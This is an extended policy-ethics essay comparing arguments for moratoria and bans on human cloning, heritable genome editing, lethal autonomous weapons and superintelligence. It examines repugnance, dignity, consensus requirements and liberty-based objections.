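Almost everyone agrees that people have a right to keep a diary private, but people disagree about whether a child has a right to an unchosen genome. If the child has suffered no injury, a defender of cloning can deny that anyone has wronged her, and it is hard to see what fact would settle the matter. The Council nevertheless put a great deal of weight on the claim that the child is wronged. It said the ultimate justification for government intervention was that the cloned child would be "seriously wronged", and not only harmed in body.

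### Why all seventeen members chose a ban

When members of the President's Council on Bioethics stated their positions on reproductive cloning, all 17 favored a ban rather than a moratorium or regulated use. They had already decided, so they had no reason to wait. The majority did recommend a moratorium on research cloning, where they thought new evidence and further debate might help people decide.

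The Council also wanted the law to express a moral judgment. It hoped a ban would serve as "a source of moral instruction" and show that a democracy could control biotechnology, and it feared losing that chance if it settled for a moratorium.

The members were less united than the vote suggests. They gave different weight to different arguments, and one or two said they might someday accept cloning in rare, defensible cases if it could be confined to them.

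The Witherspoon group was franker about the need to hurry. It warned in The New Atlantis that personal autonomy is a powerful force in American culture and that the public might not always find cloning abhorrent, so it wanted a ban while most people still agreed. This is sensible if one is sure that the majority is right, but a ban that gets its authority from a society's values is difficult to justify after those values change. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need to claim that the values are correct as well as widespread. Supporters of a moratorium would need to claim only that the values are widespread, because later citizens could vote again, but the Council did not want to take that risk.

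### Repugnance as evidence

Kass had been writing against cloning since 1967, when he answered a newspaper column by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg about its possible benefits. Thirty years later, after the news about Dolly, he noticed people were calling human cloning grotesque and revolting, often without being able to say why, and he thought they should trust this reaction. Even Ian Wilmut, who had cloned Dolly, said he would find human cloning offensive.

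Kass first published the argument in 1997. He admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he writes, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

Kass's main example is incest between a father and daughter, even if she consents. One reason to object is the genetic risk to a child, but few people would change their minds if the father were infertile. They are surer that incest is wrong than of any argument against it, and nobody thinks this makes their judgment suspect. Kass puts cloning in the same category. He concludes that widespread horror is initial evidence that a practice is wrong, so the burden of proof falls on those who call that horror timidity or superstition.

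The standard objection is that people have felt the same horror at things that were not wrong. Many white Americans once felt it at marriages between black and white people. The Witherspoon group acknowledged in The New Atlantis that racism and xenophobia often come with moralistic repugnance, and that a majority's revulsion does not prove that cloning is wrong.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had pointed out that people find colonoscopies disgusting without thinking them immoral. The group replied that Kass was writing about repugnance, which includes moral condemnation, and that nobody morally condemns a colonoscopy. This reply answers Nussbaum's example but not the objection about racism, because people who were appalled by interracial marriage also condemned it morally.

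In the essay, Kass says he thinks that divorce, births outside marriage, feminism and the gay rights movement have made it harder to argue against cloning. A reader who welcomes some of these changes may wonder whether he is repelled by cloning itself or by unfamiliar kinds of family. A friend asked Kass what he would say if humans had always reproduced asexually and somebody had just invented sex. He answered that the higher animals could not have existed without sexual reproduction. That may be true, but he avoids the question of whether people would have found sex repugnant just because it was new.

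People therefore need something other than the feeling itself to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. Kass does give reasons, most of which reappeared in the Council's report. The Witherspoon group preferred to follow the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in a 1999 lecture took the public's horror seriously and asked what people might be trying to protect. His answer was an image of the family in which people accept children they did not choose, and so learn to welcome human variety.

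On Putnam's approach, a strong and widely shared reaction is a reason to look for a wrong, and whether the objection stands depends on what people find. Horror at interracial marriage fails this test, because the reasons behind it were false. The approach also suits a pause better than a ban. If nearly everyone recoils from something and nobody can yet explain why, it is reasonable to wait while people look for the reason, but it would be rash to forbid the thing forever.

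### May a machine decide to kill?

The belief that an act can be wrong however well it works has also shaped a long diplomatic dispute about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, asked countries to adopt national moratoria on aspects of these weapons. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) uses "ban" incorrectly in its headline, since Heyns wanted a pause for international discussion.

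Governments able to build such weapons said at the time that they had no plans to use them. Heyns was not reassured, because armies had at first used airplanes and drones only for surveillance. He thought it best to act before the weapons were available and powerful interests had formed around them.

Some of Heyns's concerns were about whether the weapons could comply with the law. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and a machine might be unable to do this. It might also be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful death. But Heyns also argued that robots should not have the power of life and death over people, and this objection would remain even if the machines always obeyed the law.

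Suppose a weapon identifies combatants better than any soldier, never breaks the laws of war, and keeps such good records that a commander can always answer for what it does. It kills an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have killed. According to JURIST, Heyns would object that "machines lack morality and mortality". A human soldier understands what it means to die, and may see the enemy as someone like himself and hold his fire even when the law would let him shoot. The machine compares sensor data with a description of a target. Nobody has considered whether this particular man should die, and proponents of the argument from dignity believe he was owed at least that consideration.

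The most serious objection is that an autonomous weapon might save lives. Heyns reported the view that such weapons could make war more humane, and that rejecting them altogether might be a failure to protect life. If the machine would kill ten fewer civilians than human soldiers, someone who rejects it for the sake of the enemy soldier's dignity has to explain why that dignity matters more than ten lives. An opponent of the weapon can reply that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives, but many people will not find that enough.

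A critic can also point out that older weapons kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a position on a map may never know who was there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Defenders of the dignity argument could answer that the gunner at least chooses the place and the moment, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This answer doesn't work as well for landmines, so to be consistent these defenders should probably object to them too.

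Humans make some of the decisions, since they set the weapon's goals and switch it on. Heyns accepted this, but he doubted that a person who merely supervises the weapon has much control. A robot may decide in nanoseconds, too fast for anyone to override it. So if dignity requires a human decision, the person must have enough time and information to make it.

Some proposals in 2026 separated the two grounds quite neatly. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is about danger. The prohibition on targeting people would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon, but would allow one that shoots down missiles. People can still support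 a ban on targeting people for safety reasons. The UN human rights office warned that without a prohibition, weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva in November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

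The Pope also supports binding rules, as the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The vote does not show how many of them accept the argument from dignity. A government may have backed negotiations only because it fears facing these weapons in the hands of a richer neighbor.

### If superintelligence were safe

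Even if a superintelligence did exactly what its operators intended and they could always shut it down, someone could object in the same way to what it might do to human work, agency and self-government.

If the system did every kind of mental work better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay people for it. A government could share out the wealth so that nobody became poor, but many people also want to be needed. People could still enjoy hobbies, as they enjoy chess although computers play it better, but a surgeon whose patients were safer without her could not become useful again by operating for pleasure.

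People might also stop making their own decisions. Someone who always took the machine's advice about careers, friends and marriage might have a more successful life that was less her own. But adults already rely on doctors and lawyers, and a free society normally lets them decide how much advice to take. Critics of the technology can answer that the choice might not stay free, because companies and students who refused the machine's help would fall behind those who accepted it.

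The worry about self-government is similar. Officials might follow the machine's recommendations because these were usually right, until citizens were voting on policies whose reasons they could not understand. If the machine were obedient, citizens could vote to stop using it, but they might have lost the habit of judgment they would need to decide when.

Evidence about how people live with weaker AI systems might strengthen or weaken these objections. The objections might also lead the public to withhold the support that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, even after scientists had agreed that a superintelligent system was safe.

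It is less clear that social values justify stopping development altogether. The objection to autonomous weapons leads to a rule about one use of a machine, and a legislature could similarly reserve some jobs and decisions for people while allowing superintelligence to cure diseases. Defending a complete halt would require arguing that such rules would not last once superintelligence existed. Heyns gave a reason to think so in 2013, when he warned that once a weapon is available, vested interests may prevent anyone from controlling it. But that is a prediction about politics, and people with the same values can disagree about it.

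## The case for requiring both safety and public agreement

People who worry about both a technology's dangers and its effect on what they value can ask for a pause that ends only when scientists find the technology safe and the public agrees to its use. Supporters of this arrangement think both conditions are needed because scientists have no special authority on a country's values, and a vote cannot show whether, for example, cloned children would be healthy.

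### What the Academy panel required in 2002

The National Academies, private institutions chartered by Congress to advise the American government on science, published *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* in 2002. The panel considered only scientific and medical evidence and the protection of research subjects, and left it to others to decide whether society should accept cloning if it were safe. On that basis, the members unanimously supported a legal ban on reproductive cloning, which they called dangerous and likely to fail.

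The panel set no end date for the ban. It wanted the science reviewed within five years and lawmakers to reconsider the ban "only if at least two conditions are met". The first was that a new scientific and medical review found the procedures likely to be safe and effective. The second was that "a broad national dialogue on the societal, religious, and ethical issues" suggested that reconsideration was warranted. Meeting both conditions would give lawmakers reason to reconsider the ban but would not end it automatically.

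The panel would have started the ban on safety grounds alone but would not have reconsidered it on those grounds alone, probably because it thought danger was the only reason for a ban that it was competent to judge. It had not examined the moral objections, so it could not say they were weak, and it left room for other people to press them. This would explain why it wanted the public to have a further say once the danger had gone, which may otherwise seem inconsistent, since danger was its only reason for the ban.

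To meet the safety condition, researchers would have to show that cloned animals, including monkeys or other primates, had no more abnormalities than children born through existing fertility treatments. Failing that, they would have to show that humans differ from other animals in this respect. They would also need a way to check that the genes in a cloned human embryo were working normally and to monitor the fetus for defects. These requirements were demanding, since nobody had yet cloned a monkey.

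The panel's report made clear which experiments biologists should run, but it was much vaguer about the dialogue. It suggested that a committee authorized by the President, the health department or Congress could publish regular updates on animal cloning and consult interested groups. But it did not say who would decide what the dialogue had shown, or whether a bare majority in favor would be enough for the ban to be reconsidered.

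The panel preferred a legal ban with substantial penalties to a voluntary system or a moratorium, partly because some organizations had already announced that they intended to clone people. It recognized that a ban might set a troubling precedent for restricting research, but thought periodic reviews would reduce this problem. *U.S. Policy-makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), the National Academies' news release about the report, adds that the panel rejected informed consent as a substitute for a ban because doctors did not know enough to inform their patients fully, and the child, who would face the greatest risk, could not consent.

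### Four years to gather evidence and seek agreement

The panel wanted to permit research cloning because none of its medical reasons for the ban applied when nobody intended a pregnancy. Six months later, the President's Council on Bioethics voted ten to seven to recommend a four-year moratorium on the same research.

The Council wanted to use the four years for two purposes. Scientists would use animal studies to find out whether stem cells from cloned embryos had any medical value that other stem cells lacked. For example, a patient's immune system might accept tissue grown from an embryo cloned from his own cells. If adult stem cells worked equally well, there would be no need to clone embryos. Meanwhile, the country would try to reach a consensus on whether scientists may create human embryos for experiments. Many Americans who accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment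 thought creating embryos for research was a further step.

The majority gave a reason for seeking agreement that does not depend on which side is right. If the country allowed the research after a real debate, its opponents could not complain that everyone else had treated their views with contempt. The majority also thought the moratorium would give both sides a reason to keep working on the issue. Researchers who already had permission would have little incentive to design regulations or explain why they needed cloned embryos, and opponents would have little incentive to persuade anyone if they already had a permanent ban.

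However, this moratorium would lapse after four years if Congress did nothing, even if the animal experiments were inconclusive and the public was still as divided. Under the Academy panel's rule for reproductive cloning, the same circumstances would have kept the ban in place.

The vote for a four-year pause was ten to seven, but the ten disagreed about its purpose. When the members considered research cloning by itself, seven would have permitted it with regulation, seven would have banned it, and only three favored a moratorium. Most of the ten therefore wanted a permanent ban. The Council said that the moratorium offered these members a partial step in the right direction and time to win others over.

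Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist in the minority, thought the moratorium was illogical. In her statement to the President's Council on Bioethics, she argued that a moratorium is meant to gain information, but only the halted research could supply it. Animal studies could not replace that research, because human diseases differ from their animal versions in specific ways. Spare embryos from fertility clinics were not an adequate substitute either, because they rarely carry the diseases researchers most want to study and are often the ones clinics judged least likely to develop well. Daniel Foster, also in the minority, added that scientists needed to compare adult cells, cells from spare embryos and cells from cloned embryos side by side, and that the moratorium would remove one of the three.

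Rebecca Dresser, who supported the moratorium, asked the narrower question of whether cloning was necessary at all. She thought that research on spare embryos and on immune rejection in animals could help answer it. If one of those methods solved the rejection problem, nobody would need to clone an embryo for that purpose. But if they all failed, that would not show that cloned embryos would succeed. Her plan could therefore more easily produce a good reason to continue the moratorium than a good reason to end it.

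Blackburn also warned that delay could become "a de facto ban". Some people wanted to wait until the government had created a new body to oversee the research. She feared that such a body might never appear, which would let opponents get through administrative delay what they could not get through legislation. This is a strong objection to a pause that lasts until regulations are written, especially if the people who want the pause to continue can block those regulations. It is weaker against the Council's formal proposal, which would have expired unless Congress renewed it.

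### Heritable genome editing and the search for consensus

By 2015 biologists had a new tool called CRISPR, which made it much cheaper and easier to change a chosen piece of DNA. When a doctor uses such tools on a patient's blood cells, the patient's children do not inherit the change. In heritable genome editing, a scientist changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease could have healthy children this way, but those children could also pass any mistake on to their descendants.

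American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve organizers concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They also said any such use would need regulatory oversight, and they wanted the question revisited regularly as knowledge and social views changed.

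The organizers' concerns help explain why they wanted more than the parents' consent. Once a genetic change had spread, it would be difficult to remove and would not stay within one country. Rich families might buy advantages for their descendants that others could not afford. The organizers also asked for consensus on each proposed application rather than on the technology as a whole, so a society could agree to prevent a fatal childhood disease but refuse to let parents choose taller children.

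There was already considerable agreement among governments against the practice. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, one of the twelve organizers, later discussed a 2014 survey of 39 countries in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*. Twenty-five banned the practice by law, and four more banned it in official guidelines. In the United States, Congress forbade regulators to review proposals for trials, which had the same effect. The other nine had ambiguous rules.

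The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) moved away from requiring consensus. Its committee concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable under ten criteria, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, a restriction to serious diseases, credible evidence about risks, and "broad ongoing participation and input by the public". The public would give input throughout, but trials could go ahead even if most of the people who gave it were opposed. The committee expected people to accept the criteria for different reasons, and thought some opponents might find them strict enough to prevent every trial.

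The conclusion did not reassure opponents. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* called it a striking departure from policy in the dozens of countries that prohibited heritable genome editing. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes the German Ethics Council's view that expert opinion had changed more generally, from holding that heritable editing was impermissible as long as the risks were unknown to holding that it was permissible if they were accurately known. Unlike the earlier position, the later one leaves no room for people to refuse the technology once they know the risks.

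In November 2018, as a second summit met in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited embryos that became twin girls. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned his work and called any clinical use irresponsible for the time being. But it also proposed defining a "translational pathway" toward trials, meaning the steps by which a laboratory technique becomes a treatment. Its criteria for eventual use mentioned "attention to societal effects" but not consensus. The organizers expected public acceptability to vary by country.

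Four months later, a group led by the geneticist Eric Lander called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. The group included Baylis and Emmanuelle Charpentier, a pioneer of CRISPR. According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, nations would voluntarily commit to approving the practice only if certain conditions were met. Laboratory work on embryos could continue, as could treatments that make no heritable changes. The group renewed the demand for broad societal consensus. The US National Institutes of Health endorsed the proposal, but the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, doubted that a moratorium was the best approach.

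One comment on the proposal distinguished two kinds of moratorium. One kind gives people time to decide whether anyone should edit future generations at all. The other assumes that someone eventually will, and invites the public to comment on how. The comment appeared below *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, a Hastings Center essay by Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire of Dalhousie University. Getz drew a similar distinction between the *Nature* proposal and the earlier expert reports, though their technical conditions were much the same.

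Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR and one of the 2015 organizers, objected to a moratorium "of indefinite length". Getz and Dellaire called this something of a straw man, because the proposal was for a temporary halt. Their reply only partly answers her objection, because a country may never reach a consensus.

Medical Xpress (2019) published an objection even to a fixed-length pause, which at least ends on a known date. The objection was that any date was arbitrary, because nobody could be sure that the technique would still be unfit for use in five years.

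The presidents of the American and British academies answered the *Nature* group on the day its proposal appeared. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they accepted the need for "broad societal consensus before making any decisions" and pointed to a new international commission that would set standards. But the commission asked for less than consensus. In the International Science Council's list of its recommendations, the first forbids any pregnancy until scientists can make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones, and the second calls for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decides. The commission's report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), leaves the decision to individual countries after an informed debate.

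The commission's terms of reference partly explain the change. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Heritable human genome editing* points out, the commission's central task was to define a pathway for uses that a country had already judged appropriate. It was therefore evaluating a new medical technology, and others were to decide whether to use it.

A third summit, in 2023, still found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) says public debate is important for deciding whether anyone should use the technology. But the minimum conditions it sets are reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval, and rigorous oversight. Legal approval is easier to verify than consensus, because anyone can check whether a legislature has passed a law. It is also a weaker requirement,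 since a law can pass by one vote despite strong opposition.

*The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (2024) describes the same shift in international reports since 2015, from asking whether to use the technology toward setting conditions for its use. How long a halt lasts depends heavily on whether lifting it requires dialogue or consensus. A government can complete a dialogue by holding enough meetings, whatever people say at them, but it can't reach a consensus by its own efforts. Requiring consensus therefore protects opponents, but it also means the condition may never be met.

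### From six months to two conditions in AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organized the two best-known public calls to halt AI. Its March 2023 open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter appealed to both safety and social values. It warned that people might lose control of their civilization, asked whether they should automate even fulfilling jobs, and argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions.

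The letter's plan for the six months focused mainly on safety. Developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols while policymakers worked on regulation, but training could resume without public agreement. The Academy panel took the reverse position in 2002, when it based a ban on safety and let social values help decide when to reconsider it. Someone who signed the letter because she feared the loss of meaningful work could have seen the pause end with excellent safety protocols but without her concern being addressed.

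The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition can be lifted once both conditions are met, it is a moratorium, but one with no fixed length. The concerns listed in the preamble include human extinction, threats to national security, economic obsolescence, and the loss of freedom and dignity.

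By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Few other documents could have attracted all of them, and Hardin (2026) records in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that their reasons differ.

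The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous. Proof of safety would satisfy the concern Russell expressed, but not all of Moore's. Bengio asked for both systems incapable of harming people and a much stronger public say in the decision.

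The blogger thezvi argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement is much less restrictive than the 2023 letter in that it would not stop developers from building ordinary AI systems. If superintelligence is many years away, as some of the statement's critics believe, a reasonable version of the prohibition would have little effect for now.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made an objection similar to Blackburn's. He said he would have kept silent if the statement had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until it was proven safe, because he did not see how existing research could proceed under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. thezvi responded to the demand for proof by saying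 that nobody can strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things.

That reply lowers the standard but leaves unclear which experiments would remain legal. Researchers can study how to control weaker systems, much as embryologists can study cloned sheep. If the results do not carry over to superintelligence, scientists could reach a consensus only by building it, which the prohibition forbids.

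### How two conditions change the odds

When lifting a halt requires both safety and public agreement, the halt stays in place if either is missing. This makes it harder to end than it may appear from looking at each condition separately.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that scientists will find a technology safe within ten years, and a 40% chance that the public will agree to it by then. If neither outcome makes the other more or less likely, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The halt would then have an 80% chance of lasting more than ten years, although neither condition alone looked especially unlikely to be met.

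In practice the two are probably not independent. The table keeps the overall chances at 50% and 40% and changes only the connection between them. All the figures are invented.

| How the public responds | Chance of agreement if scientists find it safe | Chance of agreement if they do not | Chance that both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding makes no difference | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The finding reassures people | 70% | 10% | 35% |
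| The finding alarms people | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The second row would fit a public whose main worry is danger. The third could arise if people accept a technology in principle while it is remote but turn against it when companies are about to sell it. With these overall chances, the probability that both conditions hold can be anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on how the two are connected.

Requiring public agreement would add very little protection if the public accepted whatever scientists concluded. The requirement matters most when people might refuse a technology that scientists consider safe, which is also when its drawbacks are greatest. In the example where the two conditions are independent, there is a 30% chance that scientists will be satisfied and the public will not. Someone who thinks only danger can justify a halt would consider a halt in any of these cases a mistake, while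 a supporter of both conditions would say these cases are the reason to require public agreement.

If the research takes ten years and the public debate takes six, a country that does both at once can finish in ten years instead of sixteen. The Academy panel, like the 1997 commission before it, wanted the debate to continue during the halt. But people who agree in the sixth year may have changed their minds by the tenth, so the country would have to ask them again.

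### Who decides that the public has agreed?

Neither "broad societal consensus" nor "strong public buy-in" specifies how much agreement is needed or who decides whether it has been reached. According to Erler (2022), the first phrase could mean an ideal to aim for, a rule by which scientists restrain themselves, or a call for democratic government that respects the views of most citizens. If it is an ideal, a scientist could satisfy it by making an honest effort, but the democratic reading would require something like a vote.

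Baylis has given the fullest answer. *Editing the Human Genome* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2020) explains that, on her account, consensus exists when dissenters recognize that others have adequately heard them and feel able to stop opposing the decision without compromising themselves morally. This is neither majority rule nor unanimity. It is an attractive way for a society to settle a dispute, but it makes the end of the halt depend on the dissenters' state of mind. Someone who believes that embryo research is killing may feel adequately heard and still be unable in conscience to stop opposing it.

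*Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* concedes that society may never reach general agreement on some of these issues, but argues that this should not derail the process. It proposes giving people a chance to take part, be heard and contribute. That would make the condition achievable, but only by going back from requiring consensus to requiring dialogue, and opponents could reasonably feel that they had lost their protection.

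Others object that the people who demand consensus have not shown any themselves. Medical Xpress pointed out that the 2019 group called for public input without having received any. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Step in the Right Direction* welcomed the moratorium but complained that nearly all the signatories were scientists and that they gave far less space to social and moral reasons than to technical ones. These criticisms of how the group worked are fair, but they do not count against its proposal, since a halt can give the public time to speak even if a small group first suggested it.

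In the dispute over superintelligence, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that people can demand a rule before they have worked out its details, just as campaigners against child labor did not first have to define "child" or "labor". The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended statements of intent that let people see how many others share a concern before anyone writes a plan. Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

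Tegmark's argument is a good defense of a petition, but a law would have to be more specific. If Congress banned superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in but didn't define "strong," a court or an official would have to define it and would hold the real power. The safety condition has the same defect, because "broad scientific consensus" leaves open which scientists count and how many may dissent. Even the definition of superintelligence is unsettled, since it covers essentially all cognitive tasks in the statement but most of them in the institute's announcement.

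The 2002 panel compared defects in cloned animals with those in children from fertility clinics, which showed that a test can replace a vague phrase about safety. A legislature could do something similar for public agreement by requiring a referendum, or votes in two successive parliaments. Any such requirement would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a voting age, and people would at least know what they had to achieve.

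A requirement for public agreement would still have to specify whose agreement counts. The 2015 summit observed that all nations share the human genome, yet the 2020 commission let each country decide for itself. The problem is harder for superintelligence, because a system built in one country might endanger people in every other, and American voters could not consent on behalf of Brazilians. Ball feared that enforcing the prohibition everywhere would require a global organization with almost unchecked power, which he thought could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. One of his critics replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without any such organization. thezvi also doubted that the only choices were creating such an organization and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

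## The case against pausing on either ground

John Robertson, the law professor who defended cloning before the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1997, thought even a temporary ban was unjustified. He told the commission that the harms people feared were too vague and speculative to support one, and that disliking how a couple reproduces was not a good enough reason either. He wanted research to continue, and couples to have the choice once it had shown that the technique was reasonably safe. He and the commission disagreed about whether the government had to forbid anything in the meantime.

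Some opponents of a pause on AI also think that neither danger nor social values can justify a general halt, but they rely less on liberty than on the losses a halt would cause.

### The liberty argument for cloning

Robertson (2000), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*, starts from the premise that the law should protect people's choices about having children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this one of the most prominent themes among arguments for reproductive cloning, since cloning may be the only way for some people to have a genetically related child. In 1972 the Supreme Court defended the individual's freedom to decide "whether to bear or beget a child", and American law already lets infertile couples use donated eggs and in vitro fertilization. Robertson argues that couples who need cloning have the same presumptive right.

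Robertson claimed this right only for couples who lack healthy eggs or sperm or who carry a serious genetic disease. If a man produces no sperm, for example, his wife could supply the egg and carry his clone, so both would have a biological connection with the child. Robertson thought it was too early to decide whether fertile people may clone just to choose a child's genome. In 1997 he had told the commission that the case he found most difficult was a parent who raises his own clone, but three years later he defended this for infertile couples.

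The President's Council on Bioethics replied that procreation differs from the individual acts that rights usually protect because it creates a third person whom the parents may put at risk. It argued that the right to decide whether to have a child does not include a right to have one by any available means. One can reject most of the usual objections to cloning and still deny that anybody has a right to it. If there is no such right, a government would not need a compelling reason to ban cloning, and would only have to show that allowing it would probably have worse results than forbidding it.

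The next premise is that, if there is such a right, the government may limit it only by showing serious harm to others. Robertson would have restricted cloning where "tangible harm to others is likely". Ruth Macklin, who testified beside him, wanted evidence, not surmise, that the psychological burden of being a clone would outweigh the benefit of being alive. She pointed out that although a madman might commit atrocities in the name of science, governments regulate research on human subjects rather than ban it all.

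The President's Council on Bioethics accepted something close to this standard, writing that society should interfere only with harms that are "serious, important to the common good, and likely to occur". But it also held that whoever has the power to decide must first be persuaded that cloning should go ahead. These two principles conflict when there is little evidence. Nobody in 2002 could show whether cloned children would suffer psychologically. Robertson would have let the couple decide, whereas the Council's second principle would have stopped them.

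The argument also depends on the premise that offending people's values is not a relevant kind of harm. Robertson said that purely moral or symbolic concerns could properly influence which research the government pays for, but not which treatments it forbids. On this view, President Clinton was entitled to refuse federal money for cloning, but Congress would have been wrong to stop a private clinic for the same reason. Macklin called dignity a "fuzzy concept" and said that people who appeal to it should explain what violates it if no one is injured and no rights are infringed.

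Laurence Tribe objected to bans based on tradition, arguing that a society that forbids a practice such as surrogate motherhood merely because it seems unnatural risks losing "vital experimentation" in how people can live. This argument works against someone whose only objection to cloning is that it is unnatural, but it does not answer the Council, which thought that cloning would wrong the child.

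*Variations and voids*, a review of cloning laws around the world, finds that official statements against reproductive cloning are often circular or poorly considered. Politicians also cite other countries' bans as support for their own ethical views, although two countries can pass the same law for different reasons. The number of bans is therefore unreliable moral evidence, but there may be better arguments for a ban than the ones governments have given.

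Steinbock reports a related charge by Kerry Lynn Macintosh, who doubted that safety was the main reason for opposition to cloning. If it were, she argued, opponents would not keep returning to moral arguments. She may be right about some of them, but people can have two sincere reasons for the same conclusion. The number of cloned lambs that died is also evidence about safety regardless of a critic's motives.

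Finally, Robertson had to show that ordinary rules could deal with the real risks. In his 2000 article, he called laws against cloning "merely symbolic", because scientists were still far from a safe method. If they found one, he wanted the Food and Drug Administration to check its safety, and doctors to obtain informed consent and arrange counseling about the tensions that might arise in the family. He also wanted lawmakers to set rules in advance on who would raise the child, and to consider requiring consent from the person being cloned.

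This is probably the weakest part of his case. Robertson cited a letter in which the agency asserted its authority over cloning research, but he also wrote that the legality of its steps against cloning was "at least questionable". A clinic could have challenged the agency in court. Congress could have removed the doubt by giving the agency clear authority, which would have met the safety concern without a ban, but that would have required a new law after all.

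### Can a life worth living be a harm?

Robertson argues that cloning cannot harm a child who would not otherwise exist, and his argument applies even if cloning is dangerous. Harming someone normally means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so cloning harms the child only if her life is so bad that never existing would have been better. Few children, even very sick ones, have lives like that, so cloning seems to harm almost none of the children it produces.

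This argument directly challenges the safety ground for a pause. Cloning is also dangerous for the women involved. In one cattle study that the President's Council on Bioethics cited, just under a third of the pregnant cows died of complications late in pregnancy. But women can consent to the risk. If they do, and the child suffers no harm, a pause would protect nobody.

Robertson compared the claim that cloning harms the child with suits for "wrongful life", in which a disabled child claims damages for having been born. American courts have rejected nearly all of these suits. An Alabama court did so because it could not weigh a life with impairments against nonexistence. If nobody can make that comparison, however, Robertson also had no basis for claiming in 1997 that cloning benefits the child.

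The Council accepted that existence is a good, but denied that giving it to a child excuses knowingly putting her in grave physical danger. Its example was a woman who drinks or takes drugs during pregnancy. Her disabled child may later be glad to be alive, but this does not excuse the mother, who could have avoided the harm.

The comparison is inexact because the mother's drinking made her child worse off. If she had stayed sober, the same child would have been born healthy. The parents of a cloned child could have spared her the risks of cloning only by not having her. Leon Kass had given the 1997 commission a closer example, a father who transmits HIV to his child at conception. If the father had waited until he could avoid this, he would probably have had a different child, but most people would still blame him for not waiting.

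People therefore seem to judge parents partly by the risks they could have avoided, even if no particular child is worse off. That supports the Council. But a father who waits can still have a child of his own, whereas a couple who can reproduce only by cloning would have to give up having a genetically related child. How much that sacrifice matters depends on whether they had a right to such a child.

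Some defenders of cloning add that its opponents seem to tell disabled people that they should never have been born. This does not follow, because one can think that parents took an unacceptable risk and still value their child as much as any other.

### What a delay in AI would cost

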